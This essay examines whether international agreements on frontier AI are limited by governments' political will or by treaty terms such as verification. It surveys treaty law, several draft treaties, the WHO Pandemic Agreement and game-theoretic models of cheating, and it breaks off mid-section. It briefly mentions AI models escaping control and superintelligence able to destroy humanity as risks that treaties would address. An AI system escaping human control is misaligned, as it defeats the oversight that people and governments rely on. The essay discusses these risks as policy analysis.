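# Treaty terms or political will: what limits international agreements on AI

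## What "political will" and "binding constraint" mean here

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, develop or use AI. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted many such agreements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most drafts would regulate systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, the computing power that AI chips supply. Governments have meanwhile held summits, founded safety institutes and endorsed principles. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

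No major AI power has adopted any of the drafts, although some are detailed enough to sign. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full text for a coalition led by the United States and China. They judge its terms technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) if governments applied them at once, but write that "there does not yet exist the political will" to do so.

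If they are right on both counts, another year of work on treaty text would change little. But governments may also hold back because none of the proposed terms protect them from a rival that cheats, in which case the drafts need more work than they appear to. Deciding between these explanations requires some idea of what a lack of political will would look like, and what a lack of good terms would look like.

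### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, adopting it takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Elsewhere, every state that took part in the drafting must agree. A negotiation can fail at this stage because it lacks workable terms, as when nobody has found a way to check the central promise. It can also fail because the states that matter stay away or attend without intending to reach agreement.

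Signing comes next, but for more serious treaties it does not yet bind the state to the terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the process. The state's one duty after signing is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A leader therefore risks fairly little by signing.

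A state agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. At this stage, the legislature may have too little political will even when the head of government has plenty, and a badly drafted clause may lose votes that a better one would have kept.

A treaty then takes effect when the conditions in its own text are met. Treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require that these include a certain category of states. If the text has no such clause, all the negotiating states must consent. A clause that requires a reluctant state's ratification lets that state block the treaty for everyone else. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980.

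Parties to a treaty in force must carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The remedies for breach are modest. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it. If a treaty has more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Breaching a cap on AI training would plausibly have that effect, since one state's secret project could remove everyone else's reason for restraint. General treaty law therefore releases injured parties from their own promises, and any stronger remedy has to come from the treaty itself.

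Whether a party can leave a treaty also depends largely on the text. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Without an exit clause or that consent, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. An easy exit may reassure a nervous legislature during ratification but weaken the treaty years later.

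Verification is how parties to a treaty check that the others keep its rules, such as through inspections, declarations or, for AI, the tracking of chips. Enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks the rules, or to a state that stays out. Their effects overlap, because a high chance of discovery makes cheating less attractive even when no sanction follows.

Depth is harder to see. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines it as how far a treaty obliges states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. The paper responds to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. It gives the example of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at orchestra concerts, finds no more of them after rehearsals are cut by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.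 But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they can easily comply with one that requires nothing new.

Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and enforcement matters for AI because the drafts ask for a great deal. The link also makes signatures and compliance rates poor measures of success. A better measure is how far states change course because of the agreement.

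### The binding constraint

The term comes from development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, objected to the long lists of reforms that advisers gave to poor countries. Governments have limited political capital, and many items on such lists would do little for growth. Their alternative was to look for the constraint whose relief would bring the largest direct gain. In simplified form:

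gain from easing constraint j = λⱼ + effects on the other constraints

Here λⱼ (lambda) is the benefit of easing constraint j slightly, ignoring its effects elsewhere. It is zero if the constraint does not bind. The second term can be positive or negative. Cutting the tariff on an industrial input, for example, normally helps an economy, but if a high tariff still protects the finished product, the cut draws even more resources into an industry that is already too large. Hausmann and colleagues thought most of these side effects were too hard to predict, and advised reformers to ease the constraints with the largest λ, since side effects are less likely to cancel out a big direct gain.

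They identified the constraint by looking at prices. Brazil and El Salvador both had low saving, low investment and slow growth, but only Brazil was held back by a shortage of savings. It paid heavily to borrow, with a real overnight interest rate above 30 percent in 1998, and had already borrowed as much as it could abroad. El Salvador's main problem was a lack of projects worth funding. It had an investment-grade credit rating and some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because there was too little demand at home. When remittances from emigrants rose, investment did not.

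The same test applies to treaties. If good terms were scarce, we would expect governments to fund research on verification or trade concessions for a right to inspect. If drafts pile up and no government pursues them, terms look plentiful, like savings in El Salvador. The analogy is imperfect because treaty texts, unlike money, are not interchangeable. Having many drafts that no government could accept does not show that acceptable terms are plentiful.

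The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed weak institutions that had mattered less when the country was poorer. Likewise, countries may overcome a lack of political will and sign a treaty, then find five years later that they can't verify compliance well enough for it to work.

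The simplest model of the whole question scores will and design (the quality of the treaty terms) from 0 to 10 and takes the lower score:

outcome = min(will, design)

Suppose will is 2 and design is 8. The outcome is 2, the lower of the two scores. Perfecting the text raises design to 10 but leaves the outcome at 2, while two more points of will raise the outcome to 4. If will is 7 and design is 3, a campaign that raises will to 10 leaves the outcome at 3, while better verification that adds two points to design raises the outcome to 5. In the economists' notation, λ is 1 for the lower score and 0 for the other.

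The model depends on two assumptions. One is that neither political will nor treaty design can substitute for the other, so even great determination never makes up for a weak text. The other is that the two are independent, which amounts to setting the side effects in the growth formula to zero. If a credible inspection scheme would win over hesitant legislators, then better design raises political will, and the model's recommendation in the first case is wrong.

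### Political will, component by component

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) tries to make political will something analysts can examine rather than a slogan. It defines the term as the degree of committed support among key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Political will belongs to a group, so one person's resolve counts as political will only in a dictatorship. It also varies by problem, solution, place and time, so a government may have the will to fund an AI safety institute but not to cap the training of AI systems.

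The full definition has four components. The first is a sufficient set of decision-makers, meaning those who must approve, carry out and enforce the measure, and those who could block it. The set can shift, as it did during the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, when supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and then lost the 60th in a special election in Massachusetts. Even most authoritarian governments need several actors to consent to a large change, or at least to acquiesce.

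These people must also understand the problem in the same way, and the problem must be on the formal agenda. Two governments may both give frontier AI top priority, but they lack a common will if one sees it as a danger to everyone and the other sees it as a race to win.

Commitment to support the measure is the central part of the definition and the hardest to establish. Nobody can observe intent directly, so Post and colleagues look at the pressures on decision-makers and the consequences they would face for breaking their commitment.

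The last component is a shared view of a solution that could work. For example, American politicians broadly agreed that the public pension system would run short of money, but neither private accounts nor higher taxes with lower benefits had enough support, so nothing happened. This component also excludes sham measures, such as a programme that legislators approve but do not fund.

The full definition would decide the argument about AI in advance. If political will includes agreement on a workable solution, then a world without workable treaty terms lacks political will by definition, and nobody could say that only the terms were missing. Post and colleagues concede that one could drop the effectiveness clause "without wholly eviscerating" the definition. It is better to treat workable terms as part of a treaty's design. Political will then means that enough decision-makers with the power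 to act are committed to a measure and ready to bear its costs. The readiness to bear costs comes from Derick Brinkerhoff's definition in U4's *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), a brief for aid donors. Will and design still overlap somewhat, since decision-makers need some terms to commit to.

Post and colleagues treat capacity as part of political will. Brinkerhoff keeps the two apart, because officials who doubt that they can carry out a reform often decline to promise it, and outsiders then mistake the doubt for unwillingness. Pedley (2024), in the British government note *Understanding change as politics not political will*, adds that the phrase "lack of political will" often hides a collective action problem, in which all parties would benefit from acting together but each hopes the others will carry the burden, or they cannot coordinate. Two governments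 are in roughly this position if each would restrain its AI companies provided the other did the same. Whether they lack will or lack terms depends on whether any treaty could give each enough assurance that the other would comply.

### The circularity problem

People usually infer political will from results. The Duke Center for International Development's *Corruption and Political Will* describes a "black-box" effect, in which people conclude that will was present when a reform works, but can't tell whether will or something else was missing when it fails. In the simple model, an observer who sees an outcome of 2 knows only that the lower score is 2, not which score that is. If the observer defines will by the outcome, "no will" explains every failure and no evidence could count against it.

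Those who blame the terms can make the same mistake. For any treaty a government refused, they can imagine a better one it would have signed, so "the terms were wrong" also explains every failure. Neither claim means much without evidence from before the outcome. Scher and colleagues may well be right that the political will does not yet exist, but the absence of a signed treaty cannot prove it.

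Brinkerhoff's brief for U4 is useful because it lists signs of political will that an observer can check in advance. Brinkerhoff gives little weight to speeches, or to ratifying a convention without taking concrete action afterward. He gives more weight to whether the initiative came from inside the government, whether officials weighed the options themselves, whether they have built a coalition, and whether the effort continues after the initial publicity.

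Four signs of political will seem most useful for AI agreements. Budgets for inspectors, verification research and offices that could run a treaty are the easiest to measure, but they can mislead because governments sometimes study a problem at length to avoid acting on it. Burdens a government accepts before a treaty requires them are stronger evidence, such as limiting its own companies or opening its data centres to foreign inspectors. Offers to the other side are the third sign, and they are most informative when they are specific, written and include a concession the other side has asked for. Finally, votes show whether support extends beyond the leader to the people who must ratify. A government with little money or expertise may do badly on all four and still be willing, so these signs work best for powers such as the United States and China, which have the money and expertise to act.

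### Four views

Many who work on AI treaties think political will has to come first, and that once leaders want an agreement, their lawyers and engineers will produce a workable text. Some are more pessimistic and think only a crisis can create that will, not campaigning in ordinary times. Others think enough governments would already accept limits if they could be sure their rivals were keeping to them, so what they lack is verification and the other treaty terms. A fourth view is that will and terms shape each other, because good terms can persuade reluctant governments and willing governments fund work on better terms.

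These views differ on four questions. Can treaty terms create political will, so that decision-makers accept a treaty with reliable checks when they would reject one without them? Do terms still matter once political will exists, or can determined governments make almost any text work? Can terms change states' interests, by paying those that join or imposing trade penalties on those that stay out, so that a state that would otherwise refuse gains from joining? Which is scarcer for frontier AI now, adequate terms or political will?

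## The view that will comes first and the text follows

Those who think political will comes first consider it a mistake to start by asking exactly what an AI treaty would say, which is how people often respond to calls for one.

### The argument

The argument begins with how governments make treaties. Two countries negotiating a free-trade agreement start with a general wish to trade more. Each has industries it wants to protect, and neither knows what the final rules will be. During the talks, the negotiators learn each other's limits, exchange concessions, and sometimes find that no deal is possible. If they had to settle every rule before negotiating, few talks would start.

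Supporters of this view also argue that clear, widely shared goals tend to produce strong treaties. They cite nuclear weapons as an example. Almost everyone wanted to avoid nuclear war, so when governments noticed a new danger, such as weapons tests or the spread of bombs to more countries, they could judge possible rules against that goal and negotiate another treaty. Nobody planned the whole set of treaties in advance. By contrast, supporters consider the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement weak because governments never agreed what it was for.

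People who hold this view think superintelligence is closer to the nuclear case, because one sentence can state the goal: nobody builds it until there is good reason to think it is safe. Governments would still have to decide which chips to track, where to set the limits and which countries should join first. But many treaties include a procedure for updating their rules, so governments could sign before they had every answer. Negotiations also take years, so a late start leaves less time to compare options.

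The argument holds only if governments face a real common risk and the rules can be verified and enforced. Supporters believe experts have settled both points. The second condition is a large concession to those who think the terms are what is missing, because a shared goal would not be enough if nobody could detect a secret training run.

Some supporters also expect political will to provide much of the enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody is close to being able to benefit from superintelligence, and that countries that understood this would have much less reason to cheat. It adds that if a few leaders still didn't understand, an alliance of worried great powers could change their incentives.

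This depends on exactly what leaders come to believe. Suppose a leader could build superintelligence in secret. Success would be worth G to the leader, extinction would cost L, and p is the leader's own estimate of the chance of extinction. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, cheating looks attractive when:

(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L)

If extinction is 9 times as bad as success is good, the leader is tempted to cheat whenever p, the probability of extinction, is below 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders, has no reason to cheat, but one who accepts that the danger is real and still trusts the country's own engineers may have a reason.

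### Three drafts that governments could already use

The existing drafts are the best evidence that someone can write a treaty text once governments want one. All three drafts below use a trigger based on training compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which would need to fall as algorithms improved. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided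 that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Parties would report their own large concentrations of chips, but the draft leaves inspections and the enforcing agency to later negotiations "in good faith".

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, does not set a numerical threshold for oversight. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold and examine each model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

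That treaty's central clause depends on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers did not yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the British institute had said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also accept that the treaty may have to wait until the public and policymakers see the risk differently. They want companies to report AI incidents, partly to build support, because people may respond only to concrete harm.

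The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft has fifteen articles and sets three limits on training. It also bans clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table below uses the draft's figure for the chip's speed and assumes that the cluster runs at half its theoretical maximum.

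| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing | About two weeks |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model | About five months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | About four years |

A small hidden cluster would therefore take years to exceed the top limit but could exceed the lowest within a month. The top limit is also strict by the standards of existing models. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 reports that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

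Article I of the agreement bans the development and deployment of superintelligence, and Article II defines the terms. Article III creates an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and oversees a technical body. The Council's initial members are the United States and China. Article IV contains the training rules. Articles V to VII would require governments to move large clusters into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory and let inspectors check how the chips are being used.

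Developers could use better algorithms to get around a limit on compute, so Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make AI more capable or harder to monitor. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows inspections at short notice. Article XI gives a state five days to answer an inquiry. Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models. Under the last two articles, the parties would review the agreement every three years, and any state could leave with twelve months' notice.

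Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. After five more years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would train an AI that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either government could refuse approval. So the agreement would need political will from both governments for as long as it lasted.

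All three drafts leave details for later, which supports the claim that a treaty can do so. Miotti leaves the inspectors to be settled later, and Scholefield and colleagues do the same with the threshold. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex and the boundaries of banned research largely to the technical body. The drafts give weaker support to the idea that the text is finished and only political will is missing. Scher and colleagues warn that progress in AI could weaken their terms. For example, if someone trains a system that can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which the draft mostly does not restrict.

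### The Pandemic Agreement

In 2021, with COVID-19 still spreading, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that they needed a legally binding instrument on pandemics, but they wanted very different things from it. Some wanted fairer distribution of vaccines, while others cared more about stronger health systems, reliable supply chains or diseases that pass from animals to people.

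The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body of member states, adopted the pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as the first of its kind. The agreement covers most of these subjects, but its commitments are general and each country keeps control of its own health system. Those who think political will comes first believe the text tried to include everyone's project because nobody had settled its purpose.

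The Assembly also left the hardest subject for an annex, which covers a system for sharing pathogens, their genetic sequences and the benefits that come from them "on equal footing" (WHO, 2026). Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop. The agreement cannot take effect until governments settle the annex, according to Chronicle.lu's *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute*.

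Governments were supposed to finish the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026 but gave themselves another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries meeting in Geneva that month insisted on legally binding contracts, signed when a company or laboratory gets access to pathogen material. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival plans that governments discussed in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on where to keep samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when a recipient's obligations begin.

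A September round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended without consensus. Negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations said positions were moving closer. On 13 November, member states again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

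The case fits the will-first view in one respect, because governments have plenty of text to choose from. Buder reports that more than 80 states had backed draft contracts by December 2025, yet the talks still stalled. WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) took the problem to heads of government in June, which suggests its signatories thought negotiators needed a political push.

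But all sides want to stop the next pandemic, so the dispute does not look like a simple lack of purpose. They disagree about who gives up what, since many of the countries that may supply samples do not make the vaccines and fear that they will again get them last. Postponing this question helped governments adopt the agreement in 2025, but it is also why the agreement is not yet in force. An AI treaty could face the same problem. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, so the two founding members would give up quite different things for the same limit.

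### How much of the goal has to be shared

The claim that shared goals produce strong treaties can become circular, because critics of a weak treaty can always say that the goal wasn't shared. Blaming every failure on a lack of will is circular in the same way. Supporters of the claim sometimes point out that governments had agreed on little of the Pandemic Agreement's content in 2021, but they also hold that content is normally unsettled when a negotiation starts.

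A better test is whether the goal names something that states must stop doing. "Nobody builds superintelligence" does this, but "prevent pandemics" names only an outcome, and governments can disagree indefinitely about how to reach it. This distinction fairly answers the objection that "prevent disaster" is too vague to guide a treaty, and it explains why supporters treat the two cases differently.

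The act to be prohibited is hard to define. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely confirm by experiment. Their draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Miotti would also ban human-level AI, while Scholefield and colleagues would pause whatever the safety institutes found too risky. These drafters all take the risk of extinction seriously, but they chose different things to prohibit. The compute thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments with less common ground would probably differ more.

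Governments may also disagree about when a halt should end. Scher and colleagues want it to last until researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades. A government that expects a solution in two years and one that expects it in thirty could both sign a promise to wait "until it is safe" and mean very different things by it.

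The nuclear example has a similar weakness. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of nuclear weapons but failed to agree on how. Supporters reply that the American plan tried to impose a complete solution before real bargaining had begun, and that narrower treaties followed later. That is plausible, but it means countries can share a goal and still fail for many years to agree on how to reach it, and the argument for AI assumes there is little time.

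### What a draft can do before governments are willing

Critics also think the will-first view gets the order wrong. Governments want to know what they would be negotiating about before they agree to talk, and a proposal to stop AI development may keep them away. A milder offer, such as a system for warning other countries when a model shows signs of escaping control, might persuade them to negotiate.

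There is some evidence that politicians want to see terms early. MIRI says in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what specific proposals would help. MIRI wrote the draft partly to answer them. Asking for proposals takes much less commitment than supporting a bill, but a politician can hardly build a coalition for a measure that nobody has described.

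A concrete draft can also lose support. MIRI notes that 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Such a laboratory could use 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, and would then need written approval from both a Chinese and an American inspector to use more. An opponent in Congress could easily use that clause to attack the draft. *Local detours on a narrow path* raises a similar problem for China. It considers a different plan, which includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and relies partly on independent national agencies, but an agency in a one-party state may have little independence.

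Supporters reasonably reply that they do not expect governments to adopt a campaigner's draft as written, and MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents its text only as an illustration. Negotiators could find an alternative to placing a Chinese inspector in American universities. No one knows what Washington or Beijing would refuse. Either might reject a limit proposed alone but accept it as part of a larger deal, so supporters consider it premature to say that China or the United States "will never agree".

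This answer works better for clauses that negotiators can trade away without defeating the treaty's purpose than for clauses that make the treaty credible. If each government needs its own inspectors at the other's data centres before it will trust the deal, and neither legislature will admit foreign inspectors, agreeing on the goal will not resolve the impasse.

MIRI's own route to an agreement starts with much smaller commitments. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking chips and research at home. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and test verification methods together. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps. Governments on this path would work on the terms while their willingness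 is still growing, which differs from the view that the text can simply follow once the will exists.

Scher and colleagues think that governments would find the will if leaders and the public understood the danger. MIRI adds that political will is often absent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and says that popular pressure, better-informed policymakers, or an alarming crisis or near miss might create it.

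## The view that will cannot be created before a crisis

MIRI thinks public pressure or better-informed policymakers might create political will. A more pessimistic group thinks only a crisis could, at least for an agreement that requires the major powers to give something up. They argue that governments already have reasons to refuse, and that most of those reasons would remain even if policymakers were better informed.

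### Why the major powers would refuse

In the essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published on 31 March 2025, Anton Leicht argues that it is nearly impossible to reach agreements before powerful AI arrives. Leicht doubts that any set of rules would satisfy every government, because no major power has much to gain from terms that the others could accept. Many researchers assume that such rules exist and have yet to be found.

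The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply, so an agreement without it would achieve little. But if Americans wanted to restrain their AI companies, Congress or the states could do so without a treaty. The US government mostly wants things other than AI regulation from other countries, such as factories, military bases or help with export controls. Leicht does not analyze China's domestic politics, but he expects a Chinese-led agreement to fail because countries that joined it might lose access to American chips and models.

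Verification raises the price for both powers. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to run the model. Even telling a rival how much compute a model took to train may give away something useful. Smaller countries have little leverage, and the leaders in AI may see any limit they propose as an attempt to catch up. Britain did start a series of summits on AI safety, but by the time France hosted one in Paris in 2025, the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

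Leicht's point about the United States holds as long as Americans worry mainly about American companies. No American law could stop China from building a dangerous system, so a president who feared that would need Beijing's cooperation. The argument therefore depends on what leaders currently believe, and Leicht expects those beliefs to change.

States might also sign a treaty and then not comply. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, describes a "self-interest problem", in which states keep their promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, compares AI with climate change. The costs of cutting emissions fall on particular industries now, while the benefits come later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing. AI looks even harder to regulate because it also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat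 would grow as the technology improved. Outsiders could see whether an open democracy was complying, but would struggle to check a secretive state. Doctors, farmers and software developers who wanted better AI would also press their own governments to drop the limits.

But Koonin also accepts that nuclear nonproliferation worked where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Such pressure makes cheating less attractive, so a state's self-interest depends partly on how others enforce the agreement.

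### Different beliefs, and beliefs that change

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's main evidence is the response to the American "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could import advanced AI chips. Leicht argues that if other governments had understood the stakes, India would have fought its place in the middle tier and the European Union would have fought a rule that divided its members. But governments that kept quiet lost little, which weakens this evidence. The Biden administration issued the framework in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May.

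The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, are a better example. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Even a shared view might not last as long as the negotiations. Technical officials first negotiated the EU's AI Act as consumer-market regulation. Once AI became a mainstream political issue, ministers and heads of government took over and judged the earlier compromises as economic and security policy. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that the law almost failed and that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its rules for foundation models. A treaty that began as a discussion of jobs or deepfakes could face the same problem once defence ministries took an interest.

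AI also changes while diplomats negotiate. The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, notes that the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with fast-track diplomacy, and that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 3.6 in 14 months and nearly 20,000 in nine years. Drafters can partly solve this by letting a technical body update the limits, but that does not help if the governments no longer want the same things.

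### What has changed since the essay

Leicht wrote that the United States had no AI rules it might want other countries to copy. Koonin reports that California and New York laws on frontier developers took effect in 2026. That June, a presidential order created a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators, although the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. The American AI safety institute, which Leicht thought had narrowly escaped closure, survived under a new name. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI.

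Leicht also expected a wake-up call to become less likely as officials got used to AI progress. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) calls the reaction a "rare window" for preparing international policy.

None of this has produced a binding limit on frontier AI, and Leicht's view has changed little. By March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht still called an enforceable treaty the least politically feasible part of any pause. A single country that stayed out could attract the chips, money and researchers that others had turned away, and the United States lacks the influence to bring every country in. Leicht thinks the campaign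 for a pause will probably fail. If it did win enough support in Congress, Leicht expects that politicians would pass a domestic moratorium before an election and leave the treaty for later, which could move AI development to less democratic countries.

### When doing nothing costs more

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, try to explain when a deadlock like this might end. They think rapid progress may be possible only when doing nothing costs governments more than coordinating. In symbols, governments act when:

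N > C

N is the harm leaders expect from doing nothing, and C is the burden of coordinating, which good preparation lowers. A crisis raises N and weakens the people who would normally block an agreement, but N falls again when attention moves on.

Suppose an agreement requires 10 units of political will, and a crisis raises the available will from 2 to 12, after which it falls by 1 each month. Governments would have two months to agree. If earlier work on drafts and institutions had cut the requirement to 6, they would have six months. This invented example shows why people who think only a crisis can create political will still want to work on treaty terms now.

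Wilkinson and colleagues test the idea on three crises. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood why, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and stricter international rules on bank capital. COVID-19 also hurt every country, but governments argued about where it came from and competed for vaccines. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but it led to little international governance because no institution had the authority or the plans.

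Nuclear accidents make a neater comparison because they involve the same technology and the same main institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material across Europe, governments negotiated two binding conventions within five months. The Option Space contrasts this with Three Mile Island, an American reactor that partly melted down in 1979 but released little radiation. That accident changed American regulation but produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

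So even a severe crisis does not reliably create political will. The Chernobyl conventions also required far less than halting frontier AI would. They required governments to warn each other about accidents and set up a system for requesting help, but they did not require any government to close a reactor.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Leicht's essay opens with the Washington Naval Treaty, which did demand a lot. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were still competing to build battleships. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) puts money first among the reasons they stopped. France and Italy had war damage to repair. The American economy had fallen into a deep recession, and voters had turned against President Woodrow Wilson's plan to add more than 50 major warships. Warren Harding, who won the 1920 election, saw that arms limitation would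 be popular. The conference began in November 1921, and five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.



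## The view that verification and other treaty terms are what is missing

Limits on AI would be harder to check than the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Those who think treaty terms are what is missing believe governments hold back from agreements because of this difficulty.

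### Why a government that wants restraint might still refuse it

If American companies slowed down while China continued at full speed, the United States could lose its lead in a technology with great military value. Chinese leaders would face the same problem if they restrained their own developers and suspected that American labs were secretly continuing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes making cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that both sides do better by complying. Wagman does not expect the two countries to trust each other or think anyone can build perfect verification.

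An invented example shows how good the checks might have to be. Suppose a government gives a score of 3 to a world in which both sides hold back and 1 to a world in which both race. Racing alone scores 4, and holding back alone scores 0. Without checks, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other side to resume the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth:

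4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once d, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch about 78 percent of cheats.

A government that prefers an AI race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win, has no reason to sign a treaty even if inspectors would catch every violation. The argument that verification is what is missing therefore needs evidence that the important players want mutual restraint.

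### Offers to slow down if others do

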